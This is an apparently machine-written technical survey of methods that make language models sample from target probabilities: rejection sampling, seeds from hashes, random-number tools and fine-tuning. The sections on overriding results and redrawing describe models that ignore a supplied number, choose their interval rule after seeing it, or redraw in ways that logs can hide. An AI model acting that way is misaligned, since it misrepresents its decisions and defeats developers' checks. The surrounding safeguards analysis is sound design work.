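Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested the method as an alternative to training models to sample. Their targets were mathematical distributions, many of them continuous or with a large number of outcomes, and most of their models had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Generating the string could improve on ordinary sampling when a model reliably followed the instructions, but results varied between models and each sample took more computation. The method was also less accurate than their training approach. Misaki and Akiba's own results for small models and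 continuous targets are consistent with these findings, so their near-perfect results are best read as applying to capable models choosing among a few listed options.

The prompt must also ask the model to write out its calculation. Misaki and Akiba warn that a reasoning model may otherwise make up a result without using the string.

### Biased numbers and biased strings

Jang and colleagues argue that reasoning through a sampling algorithm can't fix the problem, because the random number the model supplies is itself biased. In their 70/30 test, GPT-4o's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, below the 0.7 threshold, so the TV distance was 0.30. With String Seed of Thought, the same model at the same temperature had a TV distance of 0.108 on a 70/30 choice.

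The difference probably arises because comparing a number with a threshold preserves the bias in what the model writes, while taking a remainder can reduce it. There are 43 two-decimal numbers from 0.23 to 0.65, and 12 of them end in 7, 8 or 9. If GPT-4o wrote each number equally often and chose B for those 12, it would choose B 28 per cent of the time, even though all 43 numbers are below 0.7. In practice it would write some numbers more often than others, but combining many characters reduces the effect of this unevenness.

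Jang and colleagues' explanation therefore holds for comparing a single number with a threshold, but not for every algorithm a model can carry out in text. The string did not completely remove GPT-4o's error, which is still about three times what a perfect sampler would show.

### Verbalized Rejection Sampling

Rejection sampling is a standard way to draw from one distribution by filtering draws from another. A program proposes an outcome *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), and the sampler accepts it with probability

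*a*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / (*M* *Q*(*x*)),

where *P* is the target distribution and *M* is now the largest value of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). After a rejection, the program makes a new proposal. The accepted outcomes follow *P* exactly if the acceptance probabilities are correct.

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, adapted this to language models. A program tosses a fair coin to propose 0 or 1. The prompt describes the target and the coin and gives the proposed value. The model replies T to accept the value or F to reject it.

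Suppose the target is 1 with probability 0.7. Then *M* is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. The model should accept every proposed 1, and accept a proposed 0 with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 0.43. Half of all proposals are accepted 1s and about 21 per cent are accepted 0s, a ratio of 70 to 30. Each sample takes 1.4 calls on average, and no target needs an average of more than two.

The model still has to make a random choice with a given probability, which is the task it was failing at. To test whether the indirect route helps, Xiao and colleagues used 101 target probabilities from 0 to 1 and collected 100 samples for each. In both methods, the model wrote a short explanation before it answered. They added up the TV distances over all the targets, and the table gives the average per target.

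| Model | Direct sampling | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.196 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.208 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.201 | 0.066 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.201 | 0.054 |
| Perfect sampler | 0.031 | 0.031 |

These are averages over four wordings of the target. Wording had a large effect in direct sampling. Llama's average distance was 0.251 when the prompt included only the probability of 1, and 0.124 when it included both probabilities.

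The program's coin accounts for part of the improvement. In one reply for a target of 0.75, Llama correctly calculated that it should accept a 0 with probability 1/3. It wrote that it had no random-number generator, and rejected the 0 because 1/3 is less than one half. A deterministic model that always decided this way would have an average distance of about 0.14, compared with 0.25 for a model that always gives the more likely outcome directly. But no deterministic rule could get below about 0.12, because it could only produce 1s always, never or half the time. All four models did better than that, so their decisions to accept or reject must have varied in a way that reduced the distance.

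The prompt's wording also had an effect. Xiao and colleagues removed the coin by always proposing 1, and adjusted the described target so that the correct acceptance probability matched the one they wanted. Llama's average distance was 0.117, lower than in direct sampling, but GPT-4.1-nano's rose to 0.264. Llama often left *M* out of its calculation. When Xiao and colleagues told it how to include *M*, it calculated correctly but sampled less accurately, and its distance rose to 0.183.

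Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the algorithm. They prove that if each acceptance probability is wrong by at most *e*, the final TV distance is at most *Me*/(1 − *Me*), provided *Me* is below 1. They also consider the case where the model makes no mistakes when it should always accept, which was roughly true in their experiments. Under this assumption, the limit falls to *hMe*/(1 − *hMe*), where *h* is the probability of proposing the other outcome.

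For the 70/30 target, *hM* is 0.7. Suppose the model accepts a 0 with probability 0.23 instead of 0.43, an error of 0.2. The final share of 1s is 81 per cent instead of 70, an error of about 0.11, which is within the theorem's limit of 0.16. The same error in a direct choice would change the share by the full 0.2.

The proof shows an advantage for rejection sampling only if *e* is below 1/(*hM*) − 1. This allows an error of up to 0.43 for a 70/30 target but only 0.11 for a 90/10 one. The comparison also assumes that the model's largest error is the same whether it accepts proposals or chooses directly.

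Xiao and colleagues present the method for settings where the model can't call outside tools and for studying how well models can reason probabilistically in words. But the program that tosses the coin could also make the whole choice, as with picking a random item from a batch.

### Von Neumann's method

The mathematician John von Neumann described a way to get a fair coin flip from a biased coin without knowing the bias. Each round consists of two tosses. Heads then tails counts as heads, and tails then heads counts as tails. If the tosses match, they are discarded and a new round begins. When heads has probability *p*, the two mixed results have probabilities *p*(1 − *p*) and (1 − *p*)*p*, which are equal.

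A pair succeeds with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average number of tosses for each fair result is 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

| Probability of heads | Tosses per fair result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 85% | 7.8 |
| 99% | 101 |
| 99.9% | 1,001 |
| 100% | never finishes |

GPT-4o answered heads in 85 per cent of Jang and colleagues' calls. At that rate, von Neumann's method would need about 7.8 calls per fair result. Each answer contains 0.61 bits of entropy, so a perfectly efficient method would need only about 1.6. Von Neumann's method is simple, however, and removes the bias completely.

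Software can make a 70/30 choice from fair results by treating them as the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1 and stopping once they show whether the number is below 0.7. This takes two fair results on average, or about 16 calls to GPT-4o, compared with one call for String Seed of Thought.

The calls must be independent and have the same bias. A model that writes all its tosses in one response may alternate between heads and tails, and if it alternated strictly, starting with heads, every pair would count as heads. Using different prompts for the two tosses would also break the method. If heads has a probability of 85 per cent on the first toss and 75 per cent on the second, the final result is heads 65 per cent of the time.

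Independent calls share no memory, so a program has to store the first answer, compare it with the second and decide whether to ask again. The program needs no source of random numbers and can discard all stored data once it has an action, so the absent-minded driver could use this method at each junction. The method works only if the model sometimes gives the less likely answer. GPT-4o's logits on the 70/30 target imply odds of about 1 in 2.5 million for that answer, so a single fair result would take about 2.5 million calls.

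## Randomness derived from timestamps, task identifiers and hashes

If the prompt contains a value that changes from call to call, such as the time or a task number, a model can apply a fixed rule to that value and compare the result with a threshold instead of inventing a random string.

For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the model can use the digits of a task number as it would the characters of a random string. It can add the digits, divide the sum by 10, and choose A if the remainder is below 7 and B otherwise. The digits of task 4821 add up to 15, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the model chooses A. For task 4823, the sum is 17 and the remainder is 7, so it chooses B.

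Ordinary software produces random numbers in a similar way. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes a pseudo-random number generator as a deterministic function that appears random because it starts from an incidental detail, such as the time when the program runs. A language model can use the time as this starting value, or seed, only if the time is in its prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, distinguishes an agent's wider state, which includes the time, from the text that the software passes to the model in a given call.

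### When the rule gives the right frequencies

The method produces the intended frequencies if the input varies between calls, the rule spreads the inputs evenly over the possible results, the model calculates correctly, and the model commits to the rule before it sees the result.

Timestamps often vary less than they seem to. Suppose a scheduler starts every job on the minute, at 14:05:00, 14:06:00 and so on, and the rule chooses an action from the last digit of the seconds. That digit is always 0, so the model always chooses A. The TV distance between its action distribution and the target is 0.3, and changing the threshold would not produce a mixture of actions.

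Adding all the digits of the time helps, but not always enough. If jobs start on the hour, only the hour varies. Eighteen of the 24 hours give a remainder below 7, so the model chooses A 75 per cent of the time. It chooses B at 7, 8, 9, 16, 17 and 18 o'clock every day, which an observer would soon notice.

Arithmetic mistakes have a limited effect. If the model gets the wrong result in 5 per cent of calls, its outcome distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.05 of the one the rule would produce.

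Choosing the rule afterwards can do more damage. The digit sum of 4821 leads to A, but a rule based on the first two digits would give 48, a remainder of 8 and therefore B. A model biased towards A could try both rules and choose B only if both give B. If the two results are independent and each gives B 30 per cent of the time, the probability of B falls to 9 per cent. A developer can prevent this by stating the rule in the prompt.

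### Consecutive task numbers

Even a rule that gives perfect frequencies may not give independent choices. Task numbers 4820 to 4829 produce the remainders 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each digit appears once, so the model chooses A seven times and B three times. But the three Bs come in a row, and the next ten tasks follow almost the same pattern. An opponent who knows the rule and the task number can predict every choice.

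Misaki and Akiba point out that one suitable formula can serve for every call, but they assume that each character of the string is partly unpredictable. A task counter is completely predictable, because 4822 always follows 4821, so their proofs about random strings don't solve this problem.

### Simulating a random-number generator

Gu and colleagues tested whether models could carry out a more thorough scrambling rule in their reasoning. The prompt contained a seed and the code for a simple pseudo-random generator, and the model had no way to run the code. The generator's state starts as the seed. To produce a random digit, the generator multiplies its state by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345, divides by 2³¹ and keeps the remainder as its new state. The digit is the remainder after dividing this new state by 10.

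With a seed of 1000, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly computed the new state as 1,856,145,921 and the digit as 1. The next table shows how often the models' results matched the real generator's, and the p-values from tests of whether the results were evenly distributed. For numbers between 0 and 1, Gu and colleagues counted any answer within 0.01 of the correct one as a match.

| Model | Correct, digits | Correct, numbers from 0 to 1 | p-value, digits | p-value, numbers from 0 to 1 |
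|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.3% | 19.9% | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 96.2% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94.3% | 92.3% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When Gemini-2.5-Pro had to pick random digits without a seed, its p-value was also below 10⁻³⁰⁰, so the seed and code made a large difference. But p-values of 1.00 are suspiciously high, because a perfect random sampler would get a p-value that rounds to 1.00 in only about one test in 200.

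This happens because Gu and colleagues used the number of the call plus a constant as the seed, so the seeds were consecutive. For seeds 1000 to 1009, the generator gives the digits 1, 8, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 9 and 6, and for the next ten seeds it gives 3, 8, 5, 0, 7, 2, 9, 4, 1 and 6. Each digit appears exactly once in each set. Even seeds always give odd digits, and vice versa.

The numbers between 0 and 1 are just as regular. Raising the seed by 1 adds about 0.514 to the result, and the generator subtracts 1 if the total reaches 1. If an agent chose A whenever the number was below 0.5, it would switch between A and B in about 97 per cent of consecutive calls. A model that simulates this generator perfectly would therefore pass a frequency test but still lose at matching pennies. Restarting the generator from consecutive seeds causes this pattern, whereas programs normally seed it once and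 let it run.

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, avoids the pattern because it is designed to give unrelated outputs for similar inputs. If the input also includes a secret key, an opponent who sees the task number can't calculate the result. However, SHA-256 takes 64 rounds of exact arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, and a single error would ruin the output. The program that writes the prompt would be more reliable at calculating the hash, and could include it in the prompt.

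Models fail even at a much shorter calculation. In Gu and colleagues' test, the generator draws from a normal distribution by combining two numbers between 0 and 1 with a formula called the Box-Muller transform. Gemini-2.5-Pro got less than 5 per cent of these draws right, and every model failed the test of frequencies.

The second number is harder to calculate than the first. The model gets the first by multiplying 1,103,515,245 by a four-digit seed, but then it has to multiply the same constant by the new state, which usually has nine or ten digits. In one example, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly calculated the first state as 444,797,859, but its next product was wrong from the fifth digit on. Because the generator keeps only a remainder, this small relative error changed the result completely.

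A generator also has to keep its state between draws to produce a series of numbers. Independent calls don't share state, so each one needs a new seed, and something outside the model has to keep track of the seeds. Gu and colleagues found that models choose certain seeds more often than others, so asking the model to choose its own seed brings back the original problem. In one response, Qwen3-14B tried to pick a random letter with a calculation that started from 1234.

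Another obstacle is that a model has to write out long multiplications for every draw, which Gu and colleagues call prohibitive for tasks that need repeated draws. Adding the digits of a task number takes much less work, but the results are easier to predict.

### Two decisions with the same input

A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same input, so it adds no randomness between calls with identical prompts. The model's replies may still differ because of decoding, even when the decoding seed is fixed. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent the same request through a provider's interface 50 times with the same seed, and the first three replies contained three different programs. The rule doesn't control this variation, so there is no reason for the variation to match the target probabilities.

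In the absent-minded driver problem, if a program gives the model the same task number at both junctions, the rule has the same effect as the driver's single coin toss in the bar. The average payoff is then *p*, the share of task numbers for which the rule gives "go on". At *p* = 2/3, the payoff is 2/3, which is less than the 4/3 from independent draws and the 1 from always going on.

A shared draw can be better when two decisions need to agree. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) gives an example in which two independent draws can differ and cause a forfeit, which a shared draw would avoid.

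Sometimes only part of the journeys share an input. If the proportion is *s*, the average payoff is

*s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × (4*p* − 3*p*²),

assuming that different inputs give independent results. At *p* = 2/3, this equals 4/3 − 2*s*/3, which falls below 1 once more than half the journeys share an input. Suppose the model hashes a timestamp that shows only hours and minutes, and the two calls are 15 seconds apart. Both calls fall within the same minute three-quarters of the time, so the payoff is only about 0.83.

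If the designer knows *s*, they can recover some of the loss by raising *p*. When half the journeys share an input, the best *p* is 5/6, which gives an average payoff of about 1.04. When two-thirds or more share an input, the model should always go on.

### Timestamps that differ

A timestamp precise enough to differ at the two junctions prevents shared draws, but it may also remove the need to randomize. Tewolde and colleagues define a player as absent-minded only if one course of events can pass through the same information set twice. Different timestamps put the junctions in different information sets, so if no timestamp can occur twice in one journey, some deterministic rule does at least as well as any random one. Choosing by a hash of the timestamp is itself a deterministic rule, though probably not the best one.

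How much better another rule can do depends on what the designer knows about the timing. If the first call always comes on the hour and the second at half past, the model can continue on the hour and exit at half past, which always gets the driver home and earns 4.

Now suppose journeys start at a random minute and the calls are exactly one minute apart. The time alone no longer identifies the junction, but the model can continue in even minutes and exit in odd ones. Half the journeys start in an even minute and end at home, and the other half end at the first exit. The average payoff is 2, and the model needs no randomness beyond the starting time.

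No rule can do better if each possible time is equally likely at either junction. The probability of going on is then the same at both, so the instructions "go on, then exit" and "exit, then go on" are equally likely. Only the first gets the driver home, so he can get home on at most half his journeys. Cabello and Calsamiglia derive the same maximum of 2 in *Quantum entanglement, indistinguishability, and the absent-minded driver's problem*.

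Cabello and Calsamiglia would not accept the even-minute rule as a solution to the original problem, because they require that nothing the driver can observe at a junction gives him information about which junction it is. Under the even-minute rule, a driver who arrives in an even minute can infer that he is at the first junction, because if he had started in an odd minute he would already have exited. They object to coordinated pseudo-random generators for a similar reason, since a driver who had the seed could recognize the junctions from the results. Their own solution places a pair of entangled particles at the junctions, so that the measurements always give opposite instructions without revealing the order.

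A task counter can give the model even more information than a clock. Suppose the program numbers every call it makes, uses the counter for nothing else, and tells the model to go on at even numbers and exit at odd ones. If a journey starts at an even number, the model goes on at the first exit and gets home by taking the second. That journey uses two numbers, so the next one also starts at an even number. If the first journey starts at an odd number, the model takes the first exit after one call, and the next journey starts at an even number. Every journey except possibly the first therefore earns 4.

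Hashing a timestamp makes sense when the two readings differ but the designer can't predict how, for example because the time between calls is long and irregular. With a good hash and *p* = 2/3, the payoff is about 4/3. If the two prompts are identical, as in the original problem, no calculation based on the prompt can give independent choices. The difference between the calls has to come from outside the prompt, either from the random draws in decoding or from a random number the model requests.

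## External random-number tools

A random-number tool is a function in the software that runs a model. When the model requests a number, the software generates one and adds it to the model's context, so the number can differ between runs with identical prompts. The model then only has to turn the number into an action.

### From a number to an action

Suppose an agent should take action A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.2. The agent adds these probabilities in order, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into three intervals.

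| Action | Probability | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 up to 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 up to 0.8 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 up to 1 |

The agent then requests a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the tool returns 0.62, which lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the agent takes B. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every number belongs to exactly one action. The probability that the number falls in an interval equals the interval's length, so each action gets its intended probability. The agent can put the actions in any order, as long as it fixes the order before it sees the number.

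Decoding software picks tokens in the same way, but its intervals come from the model's logits, while the intervals here come from probabilities that the model reads or writes down. Once the random number is in the context, only one action is correct, and the model should choose it with a probability close to 1. Post-trained models' tendency to concentrate probability on one answer therefore does no harm at this step.

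The absent-minded driver could request a new random number at each junction and go on if it is below 2/3. The two numbers are independent, so his average payoff is 4/3, and he can't work out from either number which junction he is at.

### Foster's results with stated probabilities

Foster repeated his two tasks, the one with stated probabilities and the matching pennies game, but gave the models a tool that returns only a number between 0 and 1. He told them in the prompt that they could request up to four numbers and decide how to use them, and that only their final answer would count. The commercial models requested numbers through their providers' function-calling interfaces, and the open-weight models did so by ending a message with a set line of text.

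When the prompt stated the probabilities, four models requested a number from the tool in every decision, and Qwen3.8 and Nemotron did so in more than 99 per cent of decisions. The next table gives the average error over the nine targets, in percentage points. All the models reasoned before they answered.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool | Perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
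| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The remaining errors are about as large as chance alone would produce. Gemma, which never chose the less likely letter without the tool, chose it with the tool in 663 of 3,840 decisions, compared with an expected 666.

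Foster points out that the tool condition also added a paragraph to the prompt and let the model continue after it received a number, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number. But the final choices closely followed the numbers, which the extra text alone would not explain.

### When models decline the tool

In matching pennies, the prompt gives no probabilities and the model has to decide whether to randomize. The next table shows how often each model requested a random number as Row's prize multiplier *k* rose. Errors are the average distance, in percentage points, from the equilibrium frequencies. A player who followed the equilibrium exactly would have an error of about 1.9 points with the commercial models' sample sizes and 1.0 with the other models'.

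| Model | Requests, *k* = 2 | Requests, *k* = 4 | Requests, *k* = 8 | Error without the tool | Error with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 100% | 99% | 17.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99% | 86% | 85% | 19.5 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 97% | 95% | 93% | 25.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 96% | 68% | 56% | 22.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 87% | 38% | 17.1 | 12.0 |
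| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 11% | 2% | 18.5 | 19.1 |

At *k* = 2, where the equilibrium is fifty-fifty, the tool produced real mixing. Two replies to the same Row prompt gave the same action about half the time with the tool, compared with 94 to 100 per cent of the time without it.

Several models used the tool less often at higher values of *k*. As Row, Gemma requested a number in 1,419 of 1,440 decisions at *k* = 2, but in only 21 at *k* = 8. Its requests as Column also fell, from 1,410 to 43, although Column's prizes never changed. Foster's description, that models decline the tool when their own prize rises, therefore cannot be the whole explanation. At *k* = 2, the payoffs give a model no reason to prefer either action. At higher values, the models' reasoning usually contains an argument for one of them, and a model that acts on that argument does not need a random number.

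Most of the error in Row's choices comes from decisions in which the model didn't request a number. Suppose a model chooses Top half the time when it requests a number and always when it doesn't. If it requests a number in a share *d* of its decisions, it will choose Top with probability 1 − *d*/2. The next table compares this prediction with Foster's results for Row at *k* = 8.

| Model | Requests as Row | Predicted share of Top | Actual share of Top |
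|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 51% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 60% | 58% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 54% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 73% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 81% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 99% | 99% |

Four of the six models remained exploitable even with the tool available. The match does not prove that more requests would have fixed those four, because the models chose when to make requests.

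### Converting a supplied number

Software can also put a random number in the prompt without waiting for a request. Gu and colleagues began each prompt with a number between 0 and 1 and then asked for a sample from a stated distribution. The table gives p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Random digit | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | about 10⁻²³² |
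| 1.7 billion | 0.0002 | about 10⁻¹⁸⁵ |
| 4 billion | 0.23 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 8 billion | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.23 | 0.78 |

The four largest models have the same p-value for digits, which would happen if they all converted the same numbers correctly. To get a digit, a model can multiply the number by 10 and round down, so 0.847 becomes 8. The models also handled unequal probabilities. For a choice among four directions, Qwen3-32B set up cumulative intervals and correctly converted 0.337 to "right".

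Sampling from a normal distribution requires a harder calculation, called inverse transform sampling. Given a number *u*, the model has to find the value below which a fraction *u* of the distribution lies. In one example, *u* was 0.02501 and the target had a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1. Qwen3-32B started from the fact that 2.5 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, then made a small correction and answered −24.9598. The models with 4 billion parameters or fewer failed this test.

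A model can use one random number for two choices if it rescales the number after the first choice. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 3.0 Pro for a value from a mixture of two normal distributions, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The supplied number was 0.639. Because this is above 0.4, the model picked the second distribution. It then calculated (0.639 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 0.399, and used that to pick a value from the distribution. Using 0.639 again without rescaling it would have been a mistake, because only numbers above 0.4 lead to the second distribution, so its lowest values would never have come up.

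Gu and colleagues warn that conversion may fail as the formulas become more complex. Conversion also takes reasoning for every draw, as simulating a generator does.

### Letting the model run code

A model that can run code can write a short program to make the choice. Silva (2024) tested this with Mistral v0.3 in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*. When the model named its move directly in matching pennies, it chose heads in 78 per cent of 1,000 replies, and in 82 per cent when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium. When asked to choose with Python code, it wrote a program that picks heads or tails with equal probability, which is correct for this game.

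Silva then changed one payoff so that the model should play heads with probability 1/5. The model again wrote a program that chose heads and tails with equal probability. It made a similar mistake in a modified version of rock-paper-scissors, where its program played each move with probability 1/3 even though scissors should have had a probability of 1/2. Silva presents only one program for each game, so these examples do not show how often the model makes this mistake.

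Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Play Dice?* that coding tools improved models' sampling somewhat, but not enough for the models to simulate human behaviour well. The newer models Foster tested did much better with a tool that returned only a number.

Correctly written code can also give biased samples. Gu and colleagues had Gemini models run Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment for code. The programs called Python's standard random functions, but the results were heavily biased toward certain digits. They suspect that the sandbox started its generator from the same seed each time, and it kept no state between calls. If both of the driver's calls went to such a sandbox, they would return the same draw, as if he had reused his single toss in the bar.

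Sampling improved when Gu and colleagues told the models to seed the generator with the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so reliably, but the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out the seeding code. Even with time-based seeds, calls made at nearly the same moment could produce related results. In one reply, Qwen3-32B wrote a program that set the seed to 42 "for reproducibility", so the program would return the same numbers every time. Gu and colleagues suggest instead using a stateful sampler, a generator that continues from where the previous call left off.

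Foster's software generated each number from a secret master seed, an identifier for the decision and the position of the request within that decision. This resembles hashing a task number, except that the software does the calculation. The method works only if every decision has its own identifier.

### Wrong probabilities and misread intervals

A random number cannot correct the probabilities a model has chosen. Playing as Column, Nemotron requested a random number in over 90 per cent of its decisions at both *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. It still chose Left in 33 per cent of replies at *k* = 4, compared with an equilibrium share of 25 per cent, and in 31 per cent at *k* = 8, compared with 12.5 per cent.

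Gemini's choices as Column are harder to interpret. At *k* = 8, it requested a number in 135 of 360 decisions but chose Left only once. If it had used the equilibrium probability in those 135 decisions, it would have chosen Left about 17 times. Gemini may have chosen a much lower probability, or it may have requested numbers and then ignored them. Foster's counts do not distinguish these explanations.

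A model can also choose the right probabilities but divide the range incorrectly. In the three-action example, ending B's interval at 0.7 instead of 0.8 would lower B's probability to 0.2 and raise C's to 0.3. Such mistakes seem rare in capable models. In Foster's task with stated probabilities, only eight of Qwen3.8's 4,306 decisions with a random number fitted neither of the two natural ways to use it, and the other five models made no such decisions.

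### Overriding the result

A model might request a random number, get one that corresponds to B, and choose A anyway. The weaker models Yang tested largely ignored the random moves that the software suggested. A model's final answer can also differ from its reasoning. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro had no tool, and a summary of its reasoning included an imagined draw of 3, but the model answered 8.

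Some overrides are hard to detect. For a 70/30 choice between A and B, a model could assign A to all numbers below 0.7 or to all numbers from 0.3 up, and either rule would give A the correct probability. But every number between 0 and 1 satisfies at least one of these rules, so a model that picks its rule after seeing the number can always justify A. If it does so every time, it will never choose B, even though each decision, taken alone, will seem to follow a correct rule.

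Foster's check of the final choices can also miss such overrides, because the likelier letter always fits one of the two rules. But his results suggest they were rare. In Gemma's 3,840 decisions with unequal probabilities, only 31 choices fitted the less common rule alone, and the less likely letter came up about as often as it should have.

A developer can prevent the problem by requiring the model to write its intervals before it requests a number. The intervals need to be in the visible message because some software deletes earlier reasoning when the conversation continues. Foster's software deleted the reasoning for Gemma and Nemotron, so neither model had access to the reasoning behind its request after the number arrived.

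### Redrawing

An agent may reject a result and request another number. Suppose it does this once whenever the number selects B, and accepts the second result. It will then take B only if both numbers select B, a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The probability of A rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and that of C from 0.2 to 0.26. With Foster's limit of four numbers, an agent that kept redrawing whenever it got B could reduce B's frequency to 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

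A log that records only the last number would not show this, because the action always matches that number. The software should record every request or allow only one per decision. Foster recorded every request. Qwen3.8 requested more than one number in 30 of 12,960 decisions and Nemotron in 17, while the other four models never did. He does not report why these two models made extra requests.

Software can also redraw by accident if it repeats a decision after an invalid reply and supplies a new number. Any action that leads to more invalid replies will then become rarer. For example, a model might write a longer justification for an unwelcome action and reach the length limit before it answers. Foster discarded 318 of Qwen3.8's 13,278 replies in the tool condition (2.4 per cent), mostly because they were cut off, so the effect could only have been small. Supplying the original number again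 would remove the effect.

### Who decides, who draws and who acts

In Foster's design, the model calls the tool and acts on the result. This suits cases where the need to randomize becomes clear during the agent's reasoning, but all the failures described above can still occur.

A developer can instead have the model write down the probabilities and let a program make the draw. Verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025 to make models' responses more varied, can be used this way. As Gu and colleagues describe it, the model writes a set of candidate responses with a probability for each. A program can then pick one at random using those probabilities. This leaves the model with the part of the task that GPT-4o did well, since its written probabilities were nearly exact when the prompt stated the target.

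Written probabilities are also easier to check. If a model writes "A 0.95, B 0.05" when the target is 70/30, the error is visible in one reply instead of hundreds. The model may write different probabilities in different calls, and the agent's action frequencies then follow their average. The program has to handle probabilities that do not add up to 1. It should also carry out the chosen action itself where it can, because a model given the result could still override it.

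Under a third arrangement, the program supplies a random number with every request, as in Gu and colleagues' conversion tests. The model cannot skip the random number or request another. But it sees the number before it settles on its probabilities, so the number can bias them. If the number is 0.62 and the model is considering a probability of 0.6 for A, raising that probability to 0.65 changes the action from B to A.

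The table shows which failures remain possible under each arrangement, assuming that the program draws correctly and carries out any action it picks.

| Failure | Model calls the tool and acts | Model writes probabilities, program draws | Program supplies a number, model acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random number | Possible | Prevented | Prevented |
| Wrong probabilities | Possible | Possible | Possible |
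| Misread intervals | Possible | Prevented | Possible |
| Overridden result | Possible | Prevented | Possible |
| Redrawing | Possible unless limited | Prevented | Prevented |

Letting the program draw the action is therefore the safest choice for an agent with a short list of actions. If the developer already knows the right probabilities, the program can make the whole decision without the model. In that case, Foster recommends prescribing the probabilities to the model and supplying the random-number tool, which leaves the final action to the model.

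### Outcomes that cannot be listed

All three arrangements require either a list of outcomes with probabilities or a formula that turns a number into an outcome. Inverse transform sampling provides such a formula for a normal distribution, which has infinitely many outcomes. No such formula exists for choosing at random among all reasonable replies to a customer's complaint, all stories a given person might tell, or all research ideas worth trying.

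A developer can list some features of a text and have a program choose them at random. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, for example, a program could have chosen the position of the correct exam answer, or the colour of the coat, before the model wrote the rest. This sets the frequencies of the listed features, but the model still writes everything else in its usual way. If the program chooses "green coat" in a seventh of calls, the model may still describe nearly the same person each time.

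Verbalized sampling has a similar limit. If a model writes five candidate stories, the program can choose only among those five. The next call may produce a different list, but the stories on it also depend on the model's own token probabilities.

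## Training models to sample the distribution they are given

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes a model's own token probabilities, unlike prompts, hashes and random-number tools. A model trained to give each action its intended probability would need no random string or tool, because decoding would make a fresh draw in every call. Such training could also help when nobody can list the possible outcomes.

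### Training toward a spread of valid answers

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, fine-tuned three chat models to spread their answers over the valid options. Before fine-tuning, one of them, Gemma 7B, answered "Anya" about 40 per cent of the time when asked for a random English first name. That name did not appear in the researchers' sample from US birth records.

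For each prompt, the developer chooses a target distribution *q* over complete answers *y*. Training then minimizes the same loss as in ordinary text prediction,

−Σ *q*(*y*) ln *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the model's probability of giving answer *y*. For a 70/30 target, a model that answers 98/2 has a loss of 1.188 nats, and a model that answers 70/30 has a loss of 0.611. The difference, 0.577, is the KL divergence between the target and the model's distribution. The remaining 0.611 is the entropy of the target, which training cannot change.

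Each answer needs a token that marks its end. Without one, the probability of "1" would be the probability of any reply that starts with "1", including "10", so the model could never give "10" a higher probability than "1".

The target distribution for random numbers from 1 to 10 was uniform. For names, Zhang and colleagues used 200 drawn from the birth records. They trained the model with LoRA, a technique that trains only small matrices added to the model's weights. These matrices came to less than 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters. The table shows results from 1,000 replies per model.

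| Model | Entropy of the numbers in nats, before / after | Different names, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 1.16 / 2.28 | 170 / 442 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.07 / 2.29 | 129 / 490 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.88 / 2.30 | 225 / 479 |
| Uniform numbers, or real names | 2.30 | 714 |

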